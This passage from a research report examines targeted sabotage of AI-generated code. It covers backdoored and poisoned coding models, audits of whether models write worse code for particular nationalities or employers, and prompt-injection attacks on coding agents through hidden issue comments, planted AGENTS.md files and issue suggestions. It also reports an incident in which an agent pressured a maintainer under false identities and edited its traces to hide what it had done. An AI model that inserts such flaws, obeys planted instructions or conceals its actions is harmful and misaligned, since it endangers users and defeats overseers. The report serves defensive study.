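where A(s) is the harm that the code s can do and D(s, C) is the chance that a user with skill C notices it. The attacker sets κ, the chance of exposure they will accept, and T(κ) is how long the malicious model survives at that setting. The payoff is negative whenever D is greater than κ. It therefore pays the attacker to give experts good code and to harm people who can't review it. These victims are targets only because they are unlikely to notice.

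They tested a much simpler trigger than this theory describes, the sentence "I cannot write code." at the end of the request. When a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, most of the five models inserted the payload every time the request included the sentence, and none did so without it. The attack also worked with five paraphrases that were not in the training data, and it worked better as the number of versions in training rose to ten. But the user stated their lack of skill in every case, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can infer a user's skill from how they ask and attack them because of it.

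### The Linux kernel experiment

The fullest demonstration of a backdoor triggered by a particular codebase comes from the security company AISLE. In July 2026, Mada, who works there, reported planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code-1.0 and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Each model was supposed to fix security bugs correctly in any project and, if the code belonged to the Linux kernel, also insert a line that writes "Hacked" to the system log. The line is harmless and stands in for whatever a real attacker would insert.

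Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were kernel fixes with the marker. Another 787 were near misses that showed the same bugs and fixes in other C projects and operating-system kernels, without the marker. The rest were 775 fixes in Python, JavaScript and Go and 136 real fixes from AISLE's own work. Mada trained one adapter for each model on a single graphics processor. This took 14 minutes for the smallest model and a few hours for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and cost about $30.

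He then gave each model 941 bug-fixing requests.

| Code in the request | Requests | Responses with the marker, in each model |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files used in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages, and real fixes | 166 | 0% |

Every backdoored model inserted the marker in all 613 kernel fixes and in none of the other 328. The original models never inserted it. The backdoored models also fixed the bug correctly every time, so a reviewer who checked only the fix would approve the code. The marker was never the first line of a function and was typically about four lines in, where it looked like a leftover from debugging.

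The 463 requests about new files matter most, because they show that the models hadn't just memorised file names, but they cover only four files. The two examples that Mada prints are very short functions with generic names, so much of the evidence that they belong to Linux may come from the file path. He says that the models recognise the kernel from paths and coding style, but he doesn't report a test with the paths removed. Such a test would make little difference to an attacker, but a user could learn from it whether hiding the paths helps.

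The results for other code are also less certain than they look. If the attack never appears in 328 requests, its true rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.9 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A rate of about one request in 110 is high enough to worry an attacker who depends on staying hidden.

AISLE sells a security product that runs on models of the customer's choice, and the post promotes it, so the company benefits if readers fear backdoored models. Mada also built and scored the models himself. The design made the attack easier in several ways:

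- The payload was the same line every time, and anyone who read the whole patch would notice it. A real attacker would want a flaw that suits each function. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that models can learn to write insecure code on a condition, but the AISLE experiment didn't test this.
- Mada chose every training example, and about a third of them carried the payload. Somebody who can only publish web pages has no such control.
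- The Linux kernel is public and very large, so there was plenty of material for both the kernel examples and the near misses. A small company's private code offers an outsider much less.
- All the requests were for security fixes, as in training. The models might not insert the marker when asked to write something new.

Despite these limits, the experiment shows that someone who controls fine-tuning can cheaply make a model sabotage one well-known project but not closely related ones.

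### How many examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model learned from over 20 times as much data as the smallest. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and a group at Oxford pretrained the models to test the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

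The planted behaviour was simple. A model produced garbled text when its input contained a fixed marker. Anthropic tested this on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the marker, and found that the attack worked almost equally well across model sizes. The result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The study did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model to recognise a particular company's repository and insert a working flaw there, which would require a more complicated trigger and payload.

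Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed even fewer examples in 2026. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model so that it used different JavaScript conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that allows remote code execution. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. The payload was more dangerous than garbled text, but the article doesn't mention a trigger or a target. Her test is therefore evidence about how easily a model learns to write vulnerable code, not about targeting.

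| What the model learned | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled text after a fixed marker | 250, in pretraining | Worked at every size tested |
| Vulnerable code, with no reported trigger | 10, in fine-tuning | Reliable |
| A malicious script after "I cannot write code." | About 50 of 18,000 | 4% in one model, 0% in the other four |
| The same | About 180 of 18,000 | From 0% to 58%, depending on the model |
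| An extra log line in the Linux kernel | 802 of 2,500 | 100% in all five models |

These experiments differ in too many ways to give a single minimum. The third and fourth rows come from Wu and Sang, who found no effect when one example in 1,000 was poisoned. They also found that longer payloads were often harder to plant. With five per cent of the examples poisoned, DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-weight model inserted a 38-character payload 95 per cent of the time and a 732-character one 71 per cent of the time. An attack that changes only one setting or one letter may therefore be easier to plant.

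The studies also differ on whether larger models are easier to poison. Paxton-Fear found that they were, while the 2025 pretraining study found that size made no difference. In Wu and Sang's test of the shortest payload, the StarCoder2 model with 3 billion weights inserted it 27 per cent of the time, the one with 7 billion 99 per cent, and the one with 15 billion 75 per cent. So a user can't assume that a larger model is harder to poison.

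Wu and Sang also tried to make the attack spread, as Thompson's compiler did. In their scenario, the malicious code searches the victim's computer for training data and adds more poisoned examples to it, so that the victim's next model has a stronger backdoor. They measured how often a lightly poisoned model produced this code but did not follow the attack through several generations of models.

### Is training too unpredictable?

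Training involves chance. The order of examples usually varies, and two runs on the same data generally end with different weights, so an attacker may not be able to rely on training to carry a planted behaviour into the weights.

The experiments mostly contradict this. Chance affects the final weights, but training still pushes the model towards the behaviour in its examples. Mada's five models came from four companies and had different internal designs, yet all learned the same condition. If training were too unpredictable to instil conditional behaviour, it would also fail to teach a model to answer Python questions in Python and JavaScript questions in JavaScript.

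The argument is stronger against an attacker who can only contribute data. Somebody who controls fine-tuning can test the model and retrain it if the backdoor fails. The author of a poisoned web page gets one attempt, and must guess how the developer will filter the training data and what else it will contain. The large differences between Wu and Sang's models suggest that such an attacker would often fail. Some other methods don't carry over well either; for example, attacks that edit the weights directly are much less effective on recent open models.

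*Sleeper Agents* is the main evidence against relying on later training to remove a backdoor by accident. In that paper, the model's conditional behaviour survived the safety training that Anthropic applied afterwards. A developer who starts from somebody else's model may therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

### What provenance shows

A complete record of who trained and altered a model, and on what data, would let a user rule out some attackers. If Alice's copy matches the weights the developer signed and published, nobody altered it afterwards, so she needn't worry about whoever uploaded it. She still has to trust the developer, its staff and everyone whose text or examples went into the training data.

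A record of the data reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) calls for independent auditors who can examine a developer's data, filters and training. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disagrees with much of Semgrep's reasoning but also wants provenance, which it says would come from an attested history of the model, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of any tampering.

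Reproducible training would be a strong check on insiders. If auditors repeated the training from the declared data and got the same weights, they would know that nobody had secretly added anything. But their model would contain any backdoor that came from the declared data. Wheeler's second compiler has the same limit. It can show that a binary matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. The auditors would still have to find the poisoned examples, perhaps 250 documents among billions, and the KIT attack shows that those examples need not contain the flaw they train the model to write.

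Even an accurate training record may also not show who controls the company named in it. For example, a government could offer a cheap coding service through a company that appears independent.

Semgrep says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This admission is more credible because Semgrep sells security tools and has an interest in the problem. But Semgrep also says that nobody has a reliable way to find a backdoor aimed at one user, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such model exists. Records would help most after somebody had found a backdoor, because investigators could use them to trace it to a dataset or an upload. The prospect of being traced may deter some attackers. A user who has the full record and no sign of an attack knows who could have planted a backdoor, but needs other evidence to judge whether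 any of them did.

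## Tests of whether existing models write worse code for particular people

Mada and others have shown that somebody could train a model to sabotage one target's code, but they have not shown whether any model in ordinary use already does so. Several groups have tested for this by giving a model the same programming task many times, changing only what the prompt says about who wants the code, and scoring the results.

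In terms of the formula Y = f(W, X, C, R), the tester keeps the weights and the task fixed, changes one fact about the user in the context, and looks for a change in the code. Because of the random numbers R, two answers to the same prompt usually differ, so the tester must collect many answers for each identity and compare averages. Reading thousands of programs by hand would take too long, so most testers use a scanner that searches code for known flaws, or have a second language model judge the code.

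### What a difference would prove

Suppose a model writes flawed code 20 per cent of the time for one group and 30 per cent for another, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance. The tester has shown that the code depends on the stated identity. The difference matters to the group that gets the worse code, whatever the cause, but the test doesn't show that anybody intended it.

If a model writes worse code for particular people, the developer might have planted a trigger. The developer might also have trained the model to avoid a political subject, and that training might have made its code worse too. The training data might contain more amateurish code from some kinds of organisation than from others. Or the identity might not matter, because any extra words in a prompt can change the answer.

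The size of the gap is some evidence of whether it was intended. Mada's backdoored models inserted their marker in every Linux kernel fix and in no others. A model that makes assorted mistakes somewhat more often for one group doesn't look like it was trained that way. But an attacker worried about exposure could train a model to insert flaws only occasionally, so a small gap doesn't rule out intent. Better evidence of intent would be the same exploitable flaw appearing repeatedly, or a sharp difference between the code written for the target and for very similar organisations.

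A test that finds no difference covers only the identities the testers thought of and the wording they chose.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known result comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. It tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers.

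The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most then described a customer, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. There were 121 configurations, including a baseline with no description. The researchers sent every task to the model five times in each configuration, which produced 30,250 answers. A language model then graded the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these grades, a CrowdStrike employee graded 85 answers by the same rules and found the grading model 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

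DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time at baseline and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, although it is about 43 per cent. It also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even larger differences.

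In one example, the researchers asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments. The model wrote a secure program when the prompt did not describe the customer. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or keys directly into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP. It still told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

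In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a whole website for a Uyghur community. The result had a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The model's websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. This comparison is less well controlled than the main experiment, because the Uyghur prompt was more complex and combined many triggers.

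DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. It sometimes planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. No outside filter was present, so the refusals must come from the weights. The refusals are clearer evidence than the difference in security that the model responds to the customer's identity, because people can detect them without a judge or a significance test. The victim can detect them too, which makes refusal a poor way to attack someone.

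CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to meet this requirement taught it to associate the groups with something bad. The insecure code would then be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation. It also gives baseline rates for two Western models but not how they changed when the prompt mentioned Tibet, so readers can't tell how specific the effect is to DeepSeek.

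### How much of the gap could be chance

CrowdStrike says that several of the differences it found are statistically significant, but doesn't name the test it used or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. This report's own rough check, based on the published design, assumes that the baseline had 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), like every other configuration.

The gap between 19 and 27.2 per cent is 8.2 points. If two groups of n answers have flaw rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical amount by which chance moves it, is

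√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With n = 250, the standard error is about 3.8 points, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors wide. If mentioning a control system in Tibet made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 3 per cent of the time. As a single comparison, the gap would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though its true size could plausibly be anything from 1 point to nearly 16.

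But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, about six would pass the 5 per cent test by chance, and about three of those would point towards worse code. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. A gap would then have to be about 3.5 standard errors, or roughly 13 points, and the gap for the Tibetan control system is well below that. The 120 comparisons also share one baseline. If its 250 answers happened to be unusually secure, many of the customer descriptions would look harmful.

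The triggers CrowdStrike singles out share an obvious theme, which counts in its favour because Tibet would be no more likely than a healthcare provider to stand out by chance. This argument would be strong if CrowdStrike had published the rates for all 121 configurations, because readers could then count how many uncontroversial customers also stood out.

CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle much of this. Its list of descriptions includes 13 named organisations, 12 other settings (counting "none") and nine places or groups (also counting "none"). If each named organisation appeared alone and each other setting appeared with every place or group, there would be 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 configurations, which matches the published total. CrowdStrike would then have 3,000 answers to prompts that mention Tibet and 3,000 answers to matching prompts that mention no place or group. Comparing the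 two sets would give a standard error of only about one percentage point.

The judge's errors may also have affected the result. If it made mistakes equally often for all customers, a real gap would look smaller. But it could create a false gap if it graded code more harshly because a comment mentioned Falun Gong. The human check of 85 answers was too small to test for this bias across 121 configurations.

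### The failed replication

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh report in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that they couldn't reproduce the effect. They were working with the researcher Neel Nanda in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

They used a judge with the same five-point scale and counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 85 per cent of the time with no trigger. One reader concluded from the model's answers that most of the code really was insecure, having first suspected that the tasks were too hard or the judge too strict. CrowdStrike's baseline was 19 per cent, so far below 85 that the two teams can't have been measuring the same thing. CrowdStrike doesn't give its full list of tasks, its instructions to the judge or the score at which it called code vulnerable, so nobody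 outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly.

Kroiz, posting as gersonkroiz, lists other tests they ran. They replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, such as whether an attacker could insert commands into a database query, and saw no noticeable difference between two triggers and a control. They also gave the model contest problems and repairs to existing software, to see whether the triggers made it worse at programming in general. It solved these normally, even when they made the prompt more openly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. In the repair tasks, it began to refuse only after they described the company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

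Kroiz and Singh warn that their approach may explain the failure, since they had no background in security and CrowdStrike had left out many details. Sample size also matters. If CrowdStrike's figures of 19 and 27.2 per cent were exactly right, a team that ran 20 tasks five times each, for 100 answers per condition, would get a significant result only about 28 per cent of the time. The table gives this chance for several sample sizes, using the same formula as before.

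| Answers in each condition | Chance of detecting the gap with one comparison | Chance with a correction for 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 2% |
| 250 | 59% | 9% |
| 410 | 80% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 80% |

Even CrowdStrike, repeating its comparison with 250 answers, would miss the gap it found about four times in ten. A high baseline rate of flaws makes a gap harder still to detect. The same proportional rise in the odds of a flaw would raise a rate of 85 per cent only to about 90 per cent, and a test with 100 answers per condition would detect that about one time in five. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a gap of 8 points, but better evidence against a very large effect, such as a model sabotaging most of the code it writes for Tibetans.

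### Booz Allen's study of Chinese models

Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Its paper *What's in America's Code?* (2026) concluded that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user appears to work for the US government, and recommended that the government ban them from its own software and from critical infrastructure.

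According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen set eight tasks. In four the model had to write a new program, in three it had to add to an existing one, and in one it had to find ten planted flaws. As in CrowdStrike's test, the prompt began with a sentence about a helpful assistant and ended with a description of the customer. The customers in the 27 versions included a US federal agency, a US bank, a Uyghur human rights group and a football fan club, and one version had no customer. The researchers used English and Chinese prompts, but the published findings cover only English. They repeated important tests up to 15 times.

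Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports which refusal rate belongs to which model. The first column of figures below shows how the vulnerability score changed when the prompt named a US federal agency, and the second shows how often each model refused mock US government tasks on subjects politically sensitive in China.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals |
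|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

In a press release of 5 June 2026, Booz Allen said that three of the four Chinese models had produced "significantly more vulnerable code". That claim is hard to justify for DeepSeek's 5 per cent. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals, and it doesn't say how many answers each percentage is based on. If the 1,016 answers were spread evenly over five models and 27 customers, there would be between seven and eight for each combination of model and customer.

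Suppose, for illustration, that a model averages three flaws per program and the tester scores 15 programs for each of two customers. If flaws occur independently, chance alone would typically make the two customers' flaw counts differ by about 21 per cent. On those assumptions, chance could explain the results for MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude but not Qwen3-Coder's 130 per cent difference, which is therefore the result most worth trying to replicate.

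The refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model refuses some tasks for one customer but not for another, the remaining answers come from a different mix of tasks, and the average number of flaws may differ even if the model writes equally good code for both customers when given the same task.

Some tests changed more than the identity. Booz Allen's longer description of a US defence contractor includes a requirement that code meet federal security standards and mentions pride in writing "hardened, production-grade code". The neutral description contains no advice about security, so comparing the two would confuse the effect of being American with the effect of asking for secure code. The figures in the table seem to come from the shorter sentence about a federal agency, which doesn't have this problem.

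The appendix also overstates its results on refusals. Booz Allen paired tasks about China with otherwise identical ones about Russia, and says that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But its chart shows DeepSeek refusing only 8 per cent of the tasks about China.

In one response, a model's reluctance may have led to worse code. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule in its reasoning against helping with military work. It wrote the code anyway, using six software packages that didn't exist. Booz Allen argues that such hidden reasoning shows some Chinese models quietly degrading their work. But this was a single response to an unusual task, and the model could also have invented the packages because it knew little about air defence.

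Booz Allen admits that it has no proof the flaws are intentional and calls its results a snapshot from one experiment. It also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI evaluation to the government and uses the report to promote its ability to test foreign models. CrowdStrike likewise sells products for securing AI systems.

Fox News asked two outside researchers about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the published evidence doesn't support the study's stronger claims. He also found the prompts unnatural, since a government employee is unlikely to tell a coding model that they work for the FBI. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers. He suspected that they were a side effect of political training and that the effect was small in practice.

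In reply to Olejnik's point about prompts, Heim also said that a coding agent could get the same information from a licence header. Neither Booz Allen nor CrowdStrike tested this. Both put the identity in a sentence at the start of the prompt, where it may influence a model more than a copyright notice or a file path would.

What Booz Allen tested is also somewhat unclear. A representative told Fox News that its team had used the Chinese models online, but according to the report, the team used both online services and local copies. A difference found online might come from the service rather than the model's weights.

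### Audits of nationality, gender and occupation

Two academic groups have studied whether a model writes different code for people of different nationalities, genders or levels of experience. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 1,055 programming contest problems. They gave the user a nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), a gender (man, woman or non-binary) and a level of experience (junior or senior developer), and compared the 18 resulting personas with a prompt that did not describe the user. After excluding incomplete answers from GPT-OSS, they had more than 35,000 programs.

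To make any effect easier to see, the researchers chose, from five ways of introducing the user's background, the one that led the models to mention it most often. The models clearly processed this irrelevant information. Gemini, for example, greeted many users in a culturally specific way and sometimes wrote its explanations in Portuguese or Spanish, although the prompts were in English.

The security results showed no such pattern. A scanner called Bandit found 40 problems, all of low severity, in about 20,000 programs by Gemini. It found 916 in 16,117 programs by GPT-OSS, with between 34 and 71 for each persona and 48 for the neutral prompt. Gupta and colleagues see no systematic difference between personas. If each problem occurred independently, the highest count, 71, would be more than three standard deviations above the average. But one program can contain several problems, so the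 high count may be due to chance.

This is only partly reassuring, because contest problems require short calculations and rarely involve passwords, databases or network connections, so a model has few opportunities to write a security flaw. CrowdStrike's tasks were much better suited to finding security flaws.

Gemini solved slightly fewer problems with every persona than with the neutral prompt, averaging 66.0 per cent against 67.6 per cent. Only the drop for the Indian, non-binary junior developer, to 64.0 per cent, remained significant after Gupta and colleagues corrected for 18 comparisons. GPT-OSS solved more problems with every persona, averaging 41.2 per cent against 36.7 per cent with the neutral prompt, and all 18 improvements were significant.

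Most of the improvement probably comes from GPT-OSS finishing more of its answers when given a persona. It often ran out of space before finishing, leaving 275 problems unanswered with the neutral prompt but only about 203 with the average persona. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of all 1,055, so unanswered problems appear to count as failures. Among finished answers, the success rate is about 50 per cent with the neutral prompt and 51 per cent with the personas (calculated from the published figures). The persona may have affected how long the model reasoned more than how well it programmed.

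Gemini's code also scored lower on a maintainability index, by nearly 10 points out of 75.6 for a Spanish woman who was a junior developer. Gupta and colleagues call the maintainability effects negligible in their summary but class this one as large in their detailed results. They note that text in the user's own language could lower the score by making programs longer. GPT-OSS showed no significant difference on this index.

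### Separating identity from noise

The largest audit shows that an uneven sample can easily mislead. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) ran 30.73 million Python programs that seven models wrote for 542 short tasks. They assigned personas to the models instead of describing the user, and varied the personas across 20 gender labels, 112 countries and 234 occupations.

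The main measure was CodeBLEU, which scores how closely a program resembles a reference solution. Average scores for different countries were further apart than those for genders or occupations in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task set. This may be due to chance, because there were fewer programs for each country than for each occupation, and averages of small samples vary more.

To measure that chance variation, Eren and colleagues shuffled the labels:

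1. They subtracted each task's average score from the scores of its programs, so that easy and hard tasks became comparable.
2. They averaged the results for each identity and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. This is the observed spread.
3. They randomly reassigned the scores within each task, so that an answer written for "France" might now count towards "Japan". Every identity kept the same number of programs for each task, but its label no longer meant anything.
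4. They recalculated the spread, and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times. The typical result is the spread that chance produces.
5. They divided the observed spread by the chance spread. A ratio of 1 means that the labels had no detectable effect.

They also estimated how much of the spread remains once chance is removed:

excess = √( observed² − chance² )

or zero if the observed spread is the smaller of the two. Some invented numbers show why the ranking can change. Suppose scores vary by 20 points from program to program, and there are 100 programs for each country and 400 for each occupation. Chance alone gives a spread of 20/√100 = 2 points between countries and 20/√400 = 1 point between occupations. If the observed spreads are 2 and 1.3 points, countries look more important, but their ratio is 1 and their excess is zero. Occupations have a ratio of 1.3 and an excess of about 0.8 points.

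The real results followed this pattern. The median ratio for countries was 1.00, so the apparent differences between them were mostly noise. For occupations it was 1.29, and the effect remained significant in 10 of the 14 combinations after correction for multiple tests. The ratio for gender was 1.35, but Eren and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular nouns in the prompt.

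The effect of occupation was tiny, with a median excess of 0.141 points of CodeBLEU. In the six combinations examined most closely, occupations changed the length of a program by about a fifth of a line and had no significant effect on whether it passed its tests. The occupations that got better or worse results also differed between models, which is evidence against a shared prejudice for or against any of them.

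Eren and colleagues didn't measure security, and their method could easily miss an attack on one group. If a model changed its code for just one of the 234 occupations, by two points of CodeBLEU, the spread would grow by only about 0.13 points (calculated here), which is less than the small effect they found. Some attacks would barely change the score, since changing one letter in a package name leaves a program almost identical to the reference. Their test is better suited to finding many small differences across a population than one large difference for a single member, which is what a targeted attack may produce.

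CrowdStrike could apply the same shuffle to the answers it collected. By repeatedly shuffling the 121 labels within each task and recalculating the largest gap, it would learn how often chance produces a gap as large as 8.2 points. This would also account for the shared baseline and the number of comparisons.

### An agent that chose its own target

All these tests measure whether a model responds to an identity that the tester has supplied. A model might also pick a target itself while pursuing a goal, and in July 2026 one did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the case in its *Incident Report*. The institute had set agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network, which it ran 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

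In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

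The incident shows a model writing harmful code and directing it at particular people without being told to, and AISI found no sign that anyone had planted a trigger. It doesn't show a model betraying the person who asked it for code, because the agent's user was AISI, whose task it was trying to complete, and not the maintainer. The agent attacked the project because it saw a possible route to its goal, so a person's identity mattered only because of what they controlled. A test that varies nationality or employer would not reveal this behaviour.

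Ten in 122 is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs weren't independent. AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, which led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents also went outside the task's scope in some runs with correct instructions. Later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI can't tell when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed they were part of the exercise.

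## How text the model reads can turn it against one user

A coding agent can write sabotaged code even if its weights are clean, because outsiders write some of what it reads. Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the user's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell them apart, as Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026).

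Ordinary computers have a similar weakness. They keep programs and data in the same memory, so attackers can make them run data as a program. Operating systems reduce the risk by marking areas of memory as either writable or executable. Language models have no widely adopted equivalent, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

### Choosing a victim by choosing a place

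An attacker chooses the victim by deciding where to put the text, so the model doesn't need to know who the user is. Suppose Alice and Bob ask for the same function, and nothing in either context names them. If the attacker leaves a malicious comment in a file that only Alice's agent opens, her context differs from Bob's. I(U; C | X, W) is then above zero, even though the comment contains no information about Alice.

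The attack's precision depends on where the attacker places the instructions. Instructions in a popular library's documentation may reach thousands of agents, while an issue report (a bug report or request filed with a project) usually reaches only the agents working on that project. An attacker can also limit whom a widely read text targets by adding a condition, such as a company's name, that the model can check against the identity signals in its context.

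| Source | Who can write it | How it reaches the model | Where the user could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue report | Usually anyone with an account | The agent opens it to label it or fix the bug | The raw text, but not always the displayed page |
| Library documentation | The library's maintainers, or someone who takes over their account | The agent reads it while installing or using the library | The documentation file |
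| Web page | Its owner, and sometimes commenters | The agent finds it in a search | The page, if the user opens it too |
| Shared rules file | Whoever published it | The tool loads it at the start | The file, before adding it to the project |
| A colleague's code | Anyone who can commit changes | The tool adds related code to the prompt | The project's history of changes |

GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in an issue, but most agents receive them in full. In July 2026 somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. The maintainer and the project's issue-sorting agent, in Nakibly and Babo's words, "read two different documents", because only the agent received a hidden comment telling it to expose an access token.

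### From a dependency to a finished edit

A library that a project depends on can reach the model indirectly. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on OpenAI's Codex with a malicious library that NVIDIA researchers wrote.

1. The project's set-up script fetches the library. The user could inspect its source code at this point.
2. The library checks whether it is running inside Codex. If so, it writes a file called AGENTS.md, where projects keep standing instructions for agents. The user could notice the new file.
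3. Codex loads the file as trusted instructions.
4. The user asks for an ordinary change. Codex makes it and also adds a five-minute delay to the program. The user could see the delay by reading the edited code.
5. Following the file's instructions, Codex leaves the delay out of its summary of the change. A user who reads only the summary will miss it.

OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. This is reasonable, since a library that can write AGENTS.md can already run code. But the agent puts the sabotage into an edit the user requested, where it may attract less suspicion. The library checks for Codex, and it could just as easily check for one company's project, so that only that company would get sabotaged code even though every user received the same library.

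A rules file that a developer downloads and adds to a project skips the first two steps. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that the best current detectors don't reliably identify malicious rules files. Instructions can also be planted in installation guides, and *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that models from all four families it tested followed them.

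The chance of a successful attack depends partly on what the user asks for, which the attacker usually can't control. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted data-stealing scripts in 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, everyday tasks in them. The attack succeeded in 45.5 per cent of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, which executes the poisoned files directly. The rate was 24.9 per cent for installing the project, 14.8 per cent for adding a feature and 8.6 per cent for fixing a bug. The agent seldom warned the user.

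### Patches that pass every test

In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) used issue reports to make agents write vulnerable code. They took real issues from SWE-bench, a standard test for coding agents, and added a suggestion that would introduce a chosen vulnerability. They worded it as ordinary developer advice, such as a way to make debugging easier. The attacker gets one attempt and needs no access to the model. Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent's patch fixed the bug, passed all the tests and contained the chosen vulnerability.

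They tried four models in each of three agent frameworks, the programs that give a model its tools. The most effective suggestion led agents to expose sensitive information, for example by writing passwords to a log. It succeeded in the following share of attempts:

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | SWE-Agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 15.0% | 43.0% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 38.9% | 21.2% | 27.4% |
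| GPT-5 mini | 24.5% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.6% |

Each figure is the share of attempts that produced a working patch, multiplied by the share of those patches that were vulnerable. For Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent, that is 91.5 per cent times 61.5 per cent. Suggestions for other kinds of flaw were much less effective. SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a database, appeared in at most 2.8 per cent of attempts. Peng and colleagues think extra logging looks like a harmless request, while models have learned to avoid code widely known to be dangerous.

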